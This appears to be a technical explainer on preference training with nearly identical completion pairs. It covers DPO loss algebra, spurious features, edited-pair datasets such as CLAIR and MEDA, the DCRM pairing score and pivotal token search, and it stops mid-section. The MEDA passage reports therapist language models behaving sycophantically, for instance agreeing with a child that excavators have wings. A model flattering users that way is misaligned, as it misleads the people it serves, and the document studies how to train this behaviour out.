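# Preference pairs that differ only slightly, and whether training on them teaches the intended distinction or a shortcut

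## How a model learns from two nearly identical completions

Preference training makes a language model more likely to give some kinds of answer than others. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from large collections of writing. Developers take two completions of one prompt, decide which is better, and adjust the model towards that one. The two completions and the judgement form a preference pair. Developers label the better completion *chosen* and the worse one *rejected*.

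In most preference datasets, the two completions differ in content, wording, tone and length all at once. A minimal pair is a preference pair whose completions are alike except for a small difference, such as one token, one phrase or the ending. Minimal pairs are attractive because the model should learn only from that difference, so whoever builds the dataset can choose what the model learns by choosing the edit. The arithmetic of training supports part of this expectation and undercuts another part, as the following example shows. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen completion is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and the rejected one is "The capital of Australia is Sydney."

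### Tokens, reward models and the DPO loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts them one at a time. At each position it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary includes an end token, often written EOS, which the model uses to stop its answer. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). In practice everyone works with logarithms (natural ones here), which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and −1.0 means a probability of about 0.37. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that a completion's log-probability is a sum, not an average, so every token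 adds its own term, including the full stop.

The older way to learn from preference pairs goes through a reward model, a model trained on the pairs to give a completion a score. Typically it is a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, links two scores r(A) and r(B) to the probability that a judge prefers A:

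P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the labels in the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and notes that adding the same constant to both scores leaves this probability unchanged. The pair therefore indicates that the Canberra answer is better than the Sydney answer, but not how good it is.

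Once the reward model exists, a second stage trains the language model to earn high scores while staying close to the reference model, a frozen copy made before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each completion by exp(reward/β), where β sets how heavily training penalises departures from the reference, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio of the best model's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both completions answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when their rewards are compared. The resulting method, DPO, therefore trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

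Write p for the probabilities of the model in training and q for those of the reference model. The margin m is how much more the chosen completion has gained over the reference model, in log-probability, than the rejected one:

m = (log p(chosen) − log q(chosen)) − (log p(rejected) − log q(rejected))

The DPO loss for one pair, and its gradient with respect to the model's weights, are then

loss = −log σ(β × m)

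gradient = −β × σ(−β × m) × (∇ log p(chosen) − ∇ log p(rejected))

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, which widens the margin if the step is small. The factor σ(−β × m) scales the step. It starts at 0.5, when the model equals the reference, and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this factor.

The push to widen the margin fades slowly. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the margin has to reach about 22 before the formula gives the label a probability of 0.9. At that point, the odds of the Canberra completion against the Sydney one are about 3.5 billion times their value in the reference model. When two completions are long and dissimilar, that change can be spread over hundreds of tokens, but in a minimal pair it has to be concentrated in a few places.

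### What cancels and what does not

A completion's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the margin splits into one term per token. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes each term as the token's log-probability under the model minus its log-probability under the reference, multiplied by the same β for every token. Terms from the chosen completion are added, and terms from the rejected one are subtracted. For the Canberra pair, if each city name counts as one token, the terms are as follows.

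| Part of the completion | Tokens in the two completions | Preceding text | What happens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is" | identical | identical | the terms cancel exactly |
| the city | "Canberra" and "Sydney" | identical | the two tokens compete directly |
| the full stop | identical | different | the terms need not cancel |
| the end token | identical | different | the terms need not cancel |

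In the opening words, the model predicts the same tokens from the same context in both completions, so it computes the same values for both and they cancel in the margin. This holds exactly at every step of training, whatever the model's weights are. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for models that extract structured records from text, where the correct and wrong records may share nearly all their brackets and field names. It notes that if the model has low confidence in a token in the shared opening, the pair does nothing to correct it, because that token has no term left in the loss. The token's probability can still drift, because all positions use the same network weights and an update at one position affects the others, but the loss does not penalize this drift.

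At the city name, both candidates come from the same probability distribution, so the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one also cancels. This leaves the gap between the raw scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney", measured against the same gap in the reference model. Melbourne's score is not involved. If the completions ended at the city name, with no full stop or end token, the pair would directly train only this gap.

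After the city, the two texts are identical again, but their contexts still differ. The model predicts one full stop after "Canberra" and the other after "Sydney", so changing either prediction changes the margin. If the probability of a full stop after "The capital of Australia is Sydney" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the margin grows by log 3, about 1.1, even though the model has learned nothing about capitals. This effect is minor in a short sentence, but in a structured record or a long answer with an early difference, most of the remaining terms may be of this kind. Fodeh and colleagues counted the tokens that determine whether a record is correct and found about 20% in a dataset of patient messages and 13% in one of scientific abstracts.

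The position of the difference therefore matters as much as its size. If the same fact is written as "Canberra is the capital of Australia." and paired with "Sydney is the capital of Australia.", the completions still differ in one word, but now nothing in them cancels. Training raises the probability of "is the capital of Australia" after "Canberra" and lowers it after "Sydney", which happens to be useful because those words now state the claim. If both sentences ended with a suffix such as "according to my atlas", training would change the probability of that phrase in the same way, even though it has no bearing on which completion is better.

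### The loss fixes only the margin

Suppose the chosen completion starts with a log-probability of −1.0 and the rejected one with −2.0. The model still equals the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. After some training, the chosen log-probability has fallen by 0.5 to −1.5 and the rejected one by 4.0 to −6.0, so the margin is −0.5 + 4.0 = 3.5. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.35), or about 0.533.

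Judged by the loss, training has gone well, but the model's probability of giving the correct completion has dropped from about 0.37 to 0.22. Several other outcomes have exactly the same loss.

| Chosen log-probability, from −1.0 to | Rejected log-probability, from −2.0 to | Margin | Loss | Probability of the chosen completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −5.0 | 3.5 | 0.533 | 0.61 |
| −1.0 | −5.5 | 3.5 | 0.533 | 0.37 |
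| −1.5 | −6.0 | 3.5 | 0.533 | 0.22 |
| −3.0 | −7.5 | 3.5 | 0.533 | 0.05 |

In the third row, the combined probability of the two completions falls from 0.50 to 0.23, so other completions gain 0.28. Some of these may be harmless variants, such as "It's Canberra," but others may be wrong in a new way, and the loss for this pair doesn't distinguish between them.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, list three ways the probabilities of the two completions can change: the chosen one rises while the rejected one falls, both rise with the chosen one rising more, or both fall with the rejected one falling more. Any of these changes lowers the DPO loss. When the probability of the chosen completion falls even though the loss improves, this is called likelihood displacement. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that it isn't always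 harmful, because a chosen completion can be better than the rejected one and still worse than what the model would have written unaided. That reason doesn't apply to the Canberra pair, where the chosen completion is correct.

### The case for small differences, and two doubts

The argument for minimal pairs is that they make it clearer which difference led to the preference. When two completions differ in forty ways, DPO cannot determine from that pair alone which of them mattered. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes weighting tokens individually, notes that the standard loss counts every token of the rejected completion alike, whether or not it is the reason for the rejection. Training on a long rejected answer with one false sentence therefore pushes the model away from all its sentences, including the true ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that completions should differ in as few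 ways as possible, because this leaves fewer irrelevant differences.

In two datasets, the same stronger model wrote every chosen completion, revising the rejected completion in one dataset and writing a fresh answer in the other. After DPO on the revisions, the best checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.55 points on a benchmark of hard questions, while the best checkpoint after DPO on the fresh answers lost 5.00 points. This is good evidence for keeping completions comparable, but weaker evidence for pairs that differ as little as the Canberra one, because the revised completions still had an average edit distance of 1,108 characters from their originals. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

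Even a small difference between two completions can include more than the property the pair is meant to teach. That property, here giving the true capital, is the intended feature. A spurious feature is a property that also differs between the completions but is not what the preference is about. "Canberra" has eight letters and "Sydney" has six. Sydney is also the larger city, the more common word in ordinary English text, and the answer many people would guess. The person who wrote the pair did not choose these differences, which came with changing the city name.

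*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows what DPO does with such properties in a simplified model, where the log-probability of a completion is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. In this model, DPO reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two completions' features, and the gradient from one pair points along the vector of those differences. A feature with the same value in both completions therefore gets no update, which is the exact form of the credit argument. Every feature that differs gets an update proportional to its difference, whether or not anyone intended it. If truth is scored as 1 or 0 and name length is measured in letters, the first step from the Canberra pair moves the weight on length twice as far as the weight on truth. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia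 and colleagues, 2026) states that intended and spurious features both enter the reward difference, so training can lower the loss through either.

A spurious feature is a shortcut if the trained model relies on it. The algebra is clearer than the evidence on how often this happens in full-size models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, a study from Scale Labs, compared training sets with 10% and 90% spurious correlation and found that models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger correlation. Preference-based methods were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning.

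The other doubt is that the similarity which makes credit assignment clear may also make the chosen completion's probability harder to raise. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that under margin-based losses, the change in each completion's log-probability depends on the gradient of the other's. The more alike the two gradients are, the more the two probabilities tend to rise or fall together, and in the paper's analysis the gradients grow more alike as the completions share more tokens.

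### One pair fits many rules

Even when the edit is perfect and the probability behaves as intended, the pair doesn't show which rule the model has learned. "Prefer true capitals", "prefer the word Canberra" and "avoid Sydney" all explain the label on the Canberra pair, and they lead to different choices only on other prompts.

| Rule | Capital of Australia: Canberra or Sydney | Capital of New South Wales: Sydney or Canberra | Capital of France: Paris or Marseille |
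|---|---|---|---|
| prefer the true capital | Canberra | Sydney | Paris |
| prefer the word "Canberra" | Canberra | Canberra | no preference |
| avoid the word "Sydney" | Canberra | Canberra | no preference |
| avoid the largest city | Canberra | Canberra | Marseille |
| prefer the longer name | Canberra | Canberra | Marseille |

All five rules fit the first column, so a model can reach the same low loss on the Canberra pair by following any of them. It can also learn a blend, as happens in the simplified model of weighted features, where a training step adds some weight to each feature that differs between the completions. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that the training data don't fully determine a reward model's scores on cases outside the data.

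A forum post about the work on spurious correlations, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, describes this geometrically, with the feature weights as a point in space. A label requires only that the weighted sum be higher for the chosen completion, which confines the point to one side of a plane. One pair therefore leaves half of all directions open. This picture is exact only if the model is a weighted sum of fixed features. Neural networks are not, according to the post, but it cites evidence that they often represent features in a roughly linear way.

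Adding pairs reduces the number of rules that fit the data. The New South Wales pair, with Sydney as the chosen answer, contradicts all four wrong rules in the table. But a memorised list of the two answers still fits both pairs, and only a prompt outside that list, such as the one about France, would reveal it.

A tie is a pair of equally good completions, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and "Australia's capital is Canberra.", used in training with a random label or with both labels. It constrains the weights more tightly than an ordinary label does. An ordinary label only requires the weights to lie on one side of the plane where the two completions' weighted sums are equal, whereas a tie pushes them towards the plane itself. If the model had begun to favour the longer sentence for its length, training on this pair would push against that preference.

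## Making pairs by rewriting one completion into the other

The Canberra pair is easy to write by hand, but many useful answers run to paragraphs and usually come from a model. *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a story with a set final sentence. If the model answers twice, one completion may retell *Little Red Riding Hood* and the other *Hansel and Gretel*. Marking the one with the right ending as preferred then also marks its fairy tale as preferred. The developer can avoid this by correcting the last sentence of one story, leaving the rest unchanged, and pairing the two versions.

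### Sampling, editing, labelling and checking

The developer first samples a completion from the model that will go through preference training, so one side of the pair contains text and faults that the model actually produces.

An editor then changes the property at issue and leaves the rest alone. The editor can be a person, a stronger model or, as in the work of Cheng and colleagues, a copy of the same model. When a model does the editing, the result depends heavily on the instruction. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' revision method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), used the stronger GPT-4-turbo to edit answers sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompt told GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher and "minimally improve a student's answer". It had to copy every part that needed no correction, reason about the changes before making them, and avoid any hint that the result was a revision.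 But the prompt also asked it to improve three properties at once, by making the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging.

In one example from the paper, Llama counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three. GPT-4-turbo corrected the number, but it also added a percentage and a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, and it dropped Llama's closing question. If the pair is meant to teach counting, every difference except the number is spurious.

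Some papers give the editor narrower instructions. *StageWell* (2026), a corpus of Chinese support dialogues based on positive psychology, assigns one quality dimension to each pair and tells the editor to improve only that one. Its rationale is that an editor free to fix everything would mix tone, added detail and length into the preference. *RewardExplainer* (2026) edits answers to find out which properties a reward model scores highly, but its editing step would also suit a preference dataset. A language model first quotes the exact words in which the property appears, and the editor works outwards from those words. It is told to preserve unrelated content, length, style and even errors. Fixing an unrelated mistake would add a second reason to prefer the new version.

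The direction of the edit usually determines the label, so the improved version becomes the chosen completion without further judgement, on the assumption that the edit worked. Cheng and colleagues found that a single attempt at repair often failed, so they have the model search for a successful one. It writes several repairs of a failed answer, judges each one, and continues from the unsuccessful ones until a repair passes. The original answer is then paired with the successful repair. The two may be several rewrites apart, so small changes can accumulate.

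The last step is to check the revisions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded those that broke the required format or changed the length too much, which reduced 32,000 prompts to 29,000 pairs. Such filters catch cases where an editor failed to follow its instructions, but someone has to read the pairs to find fluent revisions that are wrong on the substance.

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai et al., 2026) applies the whole procedure, including the expert, to language models that play the therapist in dialogues with autistic children. Under the therapy's rules, a therapist who hears a wrong answer should repeat or simplify the question and offer help, without affirming the answer. Language models often agree with the child or offer praise instead. This is a form of sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the user even when that means being inaccurate. In one test dialogue, the child says that excavators have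 wings and the model agrees.

Their method, MEDA (Minimal Edit Data Augmentation), starts with dialogues designed to elicit sycophancy. For each of 500 real dialogue histories, GPT-4.1 wrote two replacements for the child's last line, one a false statement and one an evasion. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on therapy dialogues then answered as the therapist. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was sycophantic and, with as few changes as possible, edited it into the opposite kind. An expert with four years' experience in autism intervention reviewed the resulting 1,000 training pairs and removed those that broke the therapy's rules, leaving 912. Of 200 test pairs made the same way, 182 passed. About 9% of the pairs in each set failed, even though a strong model had written them to detailed instructions.

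### Improving a bad answer or damaging a good one

MEDA edits in both directions. If the therapist model's answer was sycophantic, it became the rejected completion and GPT-4.1 repaired it. If the answer was acceptable, it became the chosen completion and GPT-4.1 spoiled it. CLAIR only repairs answers. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mostly spoils answers. It takes a correct solution to a mathematics problem and has the model insert an error into each step by replacing, swapping or deleting about ten tokens. The errors include miscalculations, wrong substitutions and missing terms. A limit on edit distance then removes pairs in which the model changed too much.

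Almost any change to a number in a correct derivation makes it wrong, so even a small model can do the editing, and Xu and colleagues saw no need to check the solution steps one by one. The chosen completion also stays in the model's own words. The drawback is that the errors are artificial, and a model gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it would never make. Xu and colleagues drew their error types from solutions the model had actually written, and used the same model as editor because it should be able to identify the tokens it tends to get wrong. After training, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 52.2% to 59.9%. But the training data also included ordinary pairs of complete right and wrong solutions, and the loss had an extra term to keep the chosen text probable, so the gain can't be attributed to the edited pairs alone.

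Repairing a bad completion starts from a genuine failure, but it leaves the editor's style on the chosen side. In CLAIR, Llama initially gave its own rejected answers a high probability and GPT-4-turbo's revisions a low one. Any habit of GPT-4-turbo's that recurs across the revisions is therefore a spurious feature that consistently marks the chosen answer. Damaging a good completion leaves traces of the editing on the rejected side, so a model could lower the loss by recognising clumsy edits rather than arithmetic errors.

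Editing in both directions puts the editor's style in both chosen and rejected completions, and the split is even if about half of the sampled answers need repair. The share in MEDA was probably not far from half, since the therapist model avoided sycophancy in 58% of the test dialogues.

*RATE* (2024) suggests another remedy. It estimates how much one attribute, such as positive sentiment, affects a reward model's score by having a language model rewrite answers to change that attribute. The rewrites also changed other things, such as grammar and tone. RATE therefore has the editor rewrite each answer a second time to restore the original attribute, then compares the two rewrites, so that the editor's side effects largely cancel. A dataset builder could do the same by having the editor spoil an answer and then repair it, and pairing those two versions. RATE used this method for measurement,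 not for training data, and a drawback would be that neither completion is the model's own text.

Length is harder to balance, because a repair often needs extra words. A therapist who corrects a child has to reject the wrong answer and ask again, while a sycophantic one can just say yes. In MEDA's training pairs, the chosen completions averaged 16.3 characters and the rejected ones 12.8, even though some pairs were made by editing the chosen completion and others by editing the rejected one. The expert also revised the test pairs by hand to keep the edits small, and their averages were 13.9 and 13.6. The two sets use different dialogues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the length gap came from the editor rather than the task.

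### How much CLAIR's gains owe to the loss

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (first released in 2024, published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2025) made the fullest comparison of edited pairs with other kinds. They built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and used each to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured how alike the completions were by the tokens found in both as a share of those found in either, and by the edit distance in characters.

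| Dataset | Chosen completion | Rejected completion | Shared tokens | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answers (CLAIR) | GPT-4-turbo's revision of the rejected one | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| Llama's own answers | the better of two, as judged by GPT-4-turbo | the worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Other models' answers | the better of two, as judged in an existing dataset | the worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |
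| Fresh answers | GPT-4-turbo's answer, written from scratch | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

The revised pairs are the closest on both measures. Two independent answers from Llama already share 39% of their tokens, so revision brought the completions only slightly closer than sampling the same model twice, though D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe the difference as wide.

The researchers then trained on each dataset with several losses. One of them, APO-zero, is useful for separating the effect of the data from that of the loss. Where DPO fixes only the margin, APO-zero has a separate term for each completion. With the gain of a completion defined as β times the change in its log-probability from the reference model, the loss is

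loss = −σ(gain of chosen) + σ(gain of rejected)

One term raises the likelihood of the chosen completion, and the other lowers the likelihood of the rejected one. The next table shows the best improvement over the untrained model, in percentage points, on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Dataset | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
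|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answers (CLAIR) | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| Llama's own answers | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |
| Other models' answers | 1.10 | 0.80 | 4.30 | 4.65 |
| Fresh answers | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

The paper's main result is a gain of 7.65 points, which took Llama from 41.45% to 49.10% and closed 45% of its gap to GPT-4-turbo. Training on the same pairs with DPO gained 0.55 points, so about seven of the 7.65 points depend on the choice of loss. With DPO, pairs made by revision do no better than pairs of Llama's own answers. They trail by 3.45 points on the June questions and are about level on the August ones. With APO-zero, they lead by 3.00 points on the June questions and 0.60 on the August ones.

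D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the interaction to the quality of the chosen text. GPT-4-turbo's revisions are generally better than what Llama would write, so a loss that makes them more probable should help. The results for APO-down, a variant that lowers the probability of both completions, fit this explanation. Even its best checkpoint on these pairs scored 1.05 points below the untrained model on the June questions.

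These figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Each comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by score on the same questions. Averaged over all 18, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points on the June version of the benchmark and 4.39 on the August version. The June version has 988 questions, so sampling error alone is about 1.6 points on each score. Just over half of the 7.65-point gain came from trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. On a second benchmark, where a language model compares answers and scores are corrected for answer length, training on pairs of Llama's own answers gave the best result.

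The advantage of revised over fresh answers is more robust, since it holds on both versions of the benchmark and grows to more than 9 points with APO-zero. The fresh answers were still good examples to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the chosen completions and ignores the rejected ones, improved the June score by 2.45 points with the fresh answers and 0.65 with the revised ones. The fresh answers did harm when the loss contrasted them with Llama's answers, as one would expect if irrelevant differences between the two were driving the updates.

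### Removing the instruction to edit minimally

The datasets in CLAIR's comparison differ in who wrote which answers. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, kept the same dialogues and the same editor, GPT-4.1, and only removed the wording about minimal changes from the editing prompts, so GPT-4.1 could rewrite the answers freely. They trained the therapist model on both versions and measured the non-sycophancy rate, the share of the 182 test dialogues in which GPT-4.1 found no sycophancy in the model's answer. Their main comparison covered DPO and four related losses, including their own TD-DPO, which gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the two answers.

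| Loss | Minimal edits | Free rewriting | Difference in points | Difference in dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.81% | 84.07% | 2.74 | 5 |
| SimPO | 77.47% | 75.82% | 1.65 | 3 |
| ConfPO | 70.33% | 67.03% | 3.30 | 6 |
| OTPO | 90.11% | 89.01% | 1.10 | 2 |
| TD-DPO | 92.31% | 87.91% | 4.40 | 8 |

Three further losses also did worse without the instruction, by 2.20 to 4.95 points. The agreement across all eight losses is encouraging, but the models were all trained on the same two datasets, so a quirk in either one would affect every result. Each difference also amounts to only two to nine dialogues.

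Most of the therapist model's improvement came without the minimal-edit instruction. Its non-sycophancy rate was 58.24% before preference training. DPO on freely rewritten pairs raised the rate to 84.07%, a gain of nearly 26 points, and the minimal-edit instruction added another 2.74 points.

The "minimal" edits were not very small either. The two completions in a training pair were on average 37% similar, by a measure based on edit distance. Average similarity was 47% when the child had stated something false and 26% when the child had evaded the question, since bringing the conversation back to its topic takes more rewriting. The answers were only about 15 characters long, so replacing a single phrase changed a large share of the text. Free rewriting lowered the average similarity to 22%. The experiment therefore compares loosely similar pairs with dissimilar ones.

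Without the instruction, the completions also got longer. The chosen ones grew to 22.8 characters on average and the rejected ones to 15.2, so the length gap between them rose from 3.5 characters to 7.6. The freely rewritten pairs may have done worse because they differed in more ways, or because length had become a stronger spurious feature, and the ablation can't separate these two explanations.

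Another experiment in the same paper complicates the argument for keeping the two completions similar. Lai and colleagues repeated the editing with two other models and trained with TD-DPO each time.

| Editor | Similarity of the completions | Length gap, in characters | Non-sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1% | 3.5 | 92.31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 2.8 | 89.56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.3% | 2.5 | 85.71% |

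The closest pairs, which also had the smallest length gap, gave the lowest rate. This is likely because weaker editors more often make small changes that don't fix the problem. GPT-4.1 also judged the final answers, which gave it an advantage as an editor, so the ranking of editors is less certain than the conclusion that similarity shouldn't be treated as a measure of quality.

### Dividing the quality gap by the distance

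Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turned that warning into a formula. Their distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM, scores a pair by how much better the chosen completion is relative to how much the two completions differ:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the quality gap, a reward model's rating of the chosen completion minus its rating of the rejected one. The edit distance e is measured in tokens, and p is the absolute difference between the two completions' log-probabilities under the reference model. If the two ratings are equal, σ(r) is 0.5 and the score is zero.

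For small gaps, σ(r) − 0.5 is close to r/4. Suppose the gap is 0.04, the edit distance 150 and the log-probability difference 49. The score is then 0.01/200, or 0.00005. If the edit distance were 350 and the other values stayed the same, the score would be half as large. Because e is not divided by the length of the answers, a pair of short answers tends to score higher than a pair of long ones with the same proportion of changes.

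Huang and Goyal compared common ways of pairing independent, unedited answers. In one, they sampled five answers per prompt from a single model and paired the best with the worst according to the reward model. In the others, they took one answer from each of two models and chose the preferred one either with the reward model or by always picking the stronger model's answer. The next table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate against an older GPT-4 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat trained with DPO. The model's win rate before training was 12.57%.

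| Source of the two answers | Label | Edit distance | DCRM × 100,000 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 itself | reward model | 427 | 4.54 | 22.36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | reward model | 370 | 2.87 | 15.89% |
| Mistral-7B | reward model | 526 | 1.59 | 15.49% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | reward model | 542 | 1.13 | 14.13% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | always Gemma | 542 | 0.43 | 13.26% |

Here the order by DCRM matches the order by win rate. Over a larger set of trained models, the correlation between a dataset's average DCRM and the improvement in win rate was 0.59. It was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations. Edit distance alone correlated at −0.51 with the improvement in win rate, and the quality gap alone at 0.43, so the combined score predicts somewhat better than either part. These correlations also reflect other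 differences between the datasets, such as which model wrote the answers.

Huang and Goyal ran a cleaner test by re-pairing answers from the same pools. For each prompt, they selected the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the one with the largest quality gap. For LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on its own answers, the average edit distance fell from 434 to 356 tokens. The average quality gap also fell, from 0.042 to 0.036, yet the win rate rose from 22.80% to 24.77%. Since the answers, the reward model and the loss were unchanged, this is good evidence that closer pairs can improve training even when the quality gap is slightly smaller. When the same model was trained on Mistral's answers, the gain was 2.30 points. LLaMA-2 gained 0.05 points with its own answers and 1.93 with Mistral's. Huang and Goyal suspect that LLaMA-2's own answers were already so similar that the selection had little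 to improve.

Part of the largest reported gain came from using a larger pool of answers. When LLaMA-3.2 was trained on pairs with one answer from Gemma and one from Mistral, re-pairing raised its win rate from 20.01% to 24.53%. But the original pairs used a single answer per model, while the new ones were chosen from the larger pool. Selecting from that pool by quality gap alone gave a win rate of 21.72%, so closeness accounts for 2.81 of the 4.52 points.

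Huang and Goyal also tried selecting pairs by similarity alone. When they removed the quality gap from the formula, LLaMA-2's win rate after training on its own answers was 14.81%, compared with 22.41% with the full formula. The two most similar of five answers are often about equally good, so the preference label reflects little difference in quality. An editor who changes a fact on purpose creates a small difference that matters, which a search for similar answers usually doesn't find.

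### Pairs of images with the same background

Image generation allows a more direct comparison because the entire background can stay fixed. In *Di3PO*, Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach an image model to spell words correctly. They had a stronger image model draw the same scene in two side-by-side panels, one with the correct word and the other with a misspelling, and then they cut the picture in half. A language model that can read images checked that the backgrounds matched and the words differed. They used the resulting 300 pairs to train Stable Diffusion XL with a version of DPO for images.

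On 2,000 new prompts, the share of words the trained model got wrong fell from 72% to 65%. DPO on pairs with differing backgrounds raised it to 74%, and supervised fine-tuning on the correct images alone left it at 72%. The 95% intervals are roughly ±1 percentage point, much narrower than the 9-point gap between the two DPO runs. As in CLAIR, training on good examples alone was not enough, and the contrast helped only when little else differed within a pair.

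This is sound evidence for one narrow task. Reddy and colleagues say only that the backgrounds varied in the baseline pairs, so those pairs may have differed from theirs in other ways. Their own pairs also had an unintended regularity. The correct word was always in the left panel, so any systematic difference between the left and right halves of a generated picture was present in every pair.

### What else changes when the difference shrinks

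Overall, the comparisons favour pairs with fewer irrelevant differences, as long as one completion is still clearly better. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the similarity itself, because lightly editing an answer has at least two other effects.

Rewriting one completion into the other keeps their lengths closer together, as the MEDA ablation shows. To attribute an effect to the closeness of the pair, a study would have to hold the length gap fixed while varying the rest of the text, and none of these studies did. Selection by DCRM has a similar weakness, since favoring small edit distances can also favor short answers.

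Light editing also keeps the chosen completion close to the model's own writing, because the rejected completion in CLAIR is sampled from the model. Huang and Goyal's results suggest that this matters separately from how similar the two completions are. Gemma's answers formed closer pairs than LLaMA-2's own, with an edit distance of 370 against 427, yet LLaMA-2 learned far more from its own. For LLaMA-3.2 the order was reversed, with 24.57% after training on Gemma's pairs and 22.80% after training on its own, so the source of the text doesn't determine the result by itself either.

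The caution about scale for CLAIR's long revisions also applies to the DCRM and MEDA pairs, because all these studies compare large differences with somewhat smaller ones. When a pair differs in only about ten tokens, likelihood displacement becomes a risk, which is why Xu and colleagues added the extra term to their loss.

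## Making pairs that share a beginning and differ in one token or in the ending

Keeping the beginning of a completion fixed and letting two versions diverge at a chosen point gives tighter control over how they differ than editing a finished completion. Edits tend to leave changed words scattered through the text, and every word after the first change has a different context in the two versions. A shared beginning acts as an extension of the prompt and cancels in the DPO loss, so the pair trains the model only on what follows, which can be a single token on each side or two whole continuations. Choosing where the versions diverge is difficult because at most positions in a long answer, the next token hardly affects whether the answer will be good.

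### Searching for the token that decides the answer

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) introduced pivotal token search, an automatic way to find such points. Microsoft used it to train Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. The method needs questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. To estimate the success rate of a partial answer, the model continues it many times, and a checker measures the share of continuations that end correctly. A token is pivotal if adding it changes the success rate by more than a set threshold.

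Estimating the success rate after every token takes a lot of computation, so the search splits the text recursively. Suppose the prompt is "A jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" The right answer is $100, but the model writes "The discount was 20%, so add 20%" and then answers $96. If the comma and each "20%" count as one token, the quoted text has eight tokens. A search with a threshold of 0.2 could then run as follows, with invented success rates.

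| Segment | Success rate before and after it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| all eight tokens | 0.50 and 0.05 | large change, so split in half |
| "The discount was 20%" | 0.50 and 0.52 | small change, so discard |
| ", so add 20%" | 0.52 and 0.05 | large change, so split in half |
| ", so" | 0.52 and 0.48 | small change, so discard |
| "add 20%" | 0.48 and 0.05 | large change, so split in half |
| "add" | 0.48 and 0.10 | large change in a single token, so keep as pivotal |
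| "20%" | 0.10 and 0.05 | small change, so discard |

The search needed five estimates instead of nine, and the saving grows with the length of the text.

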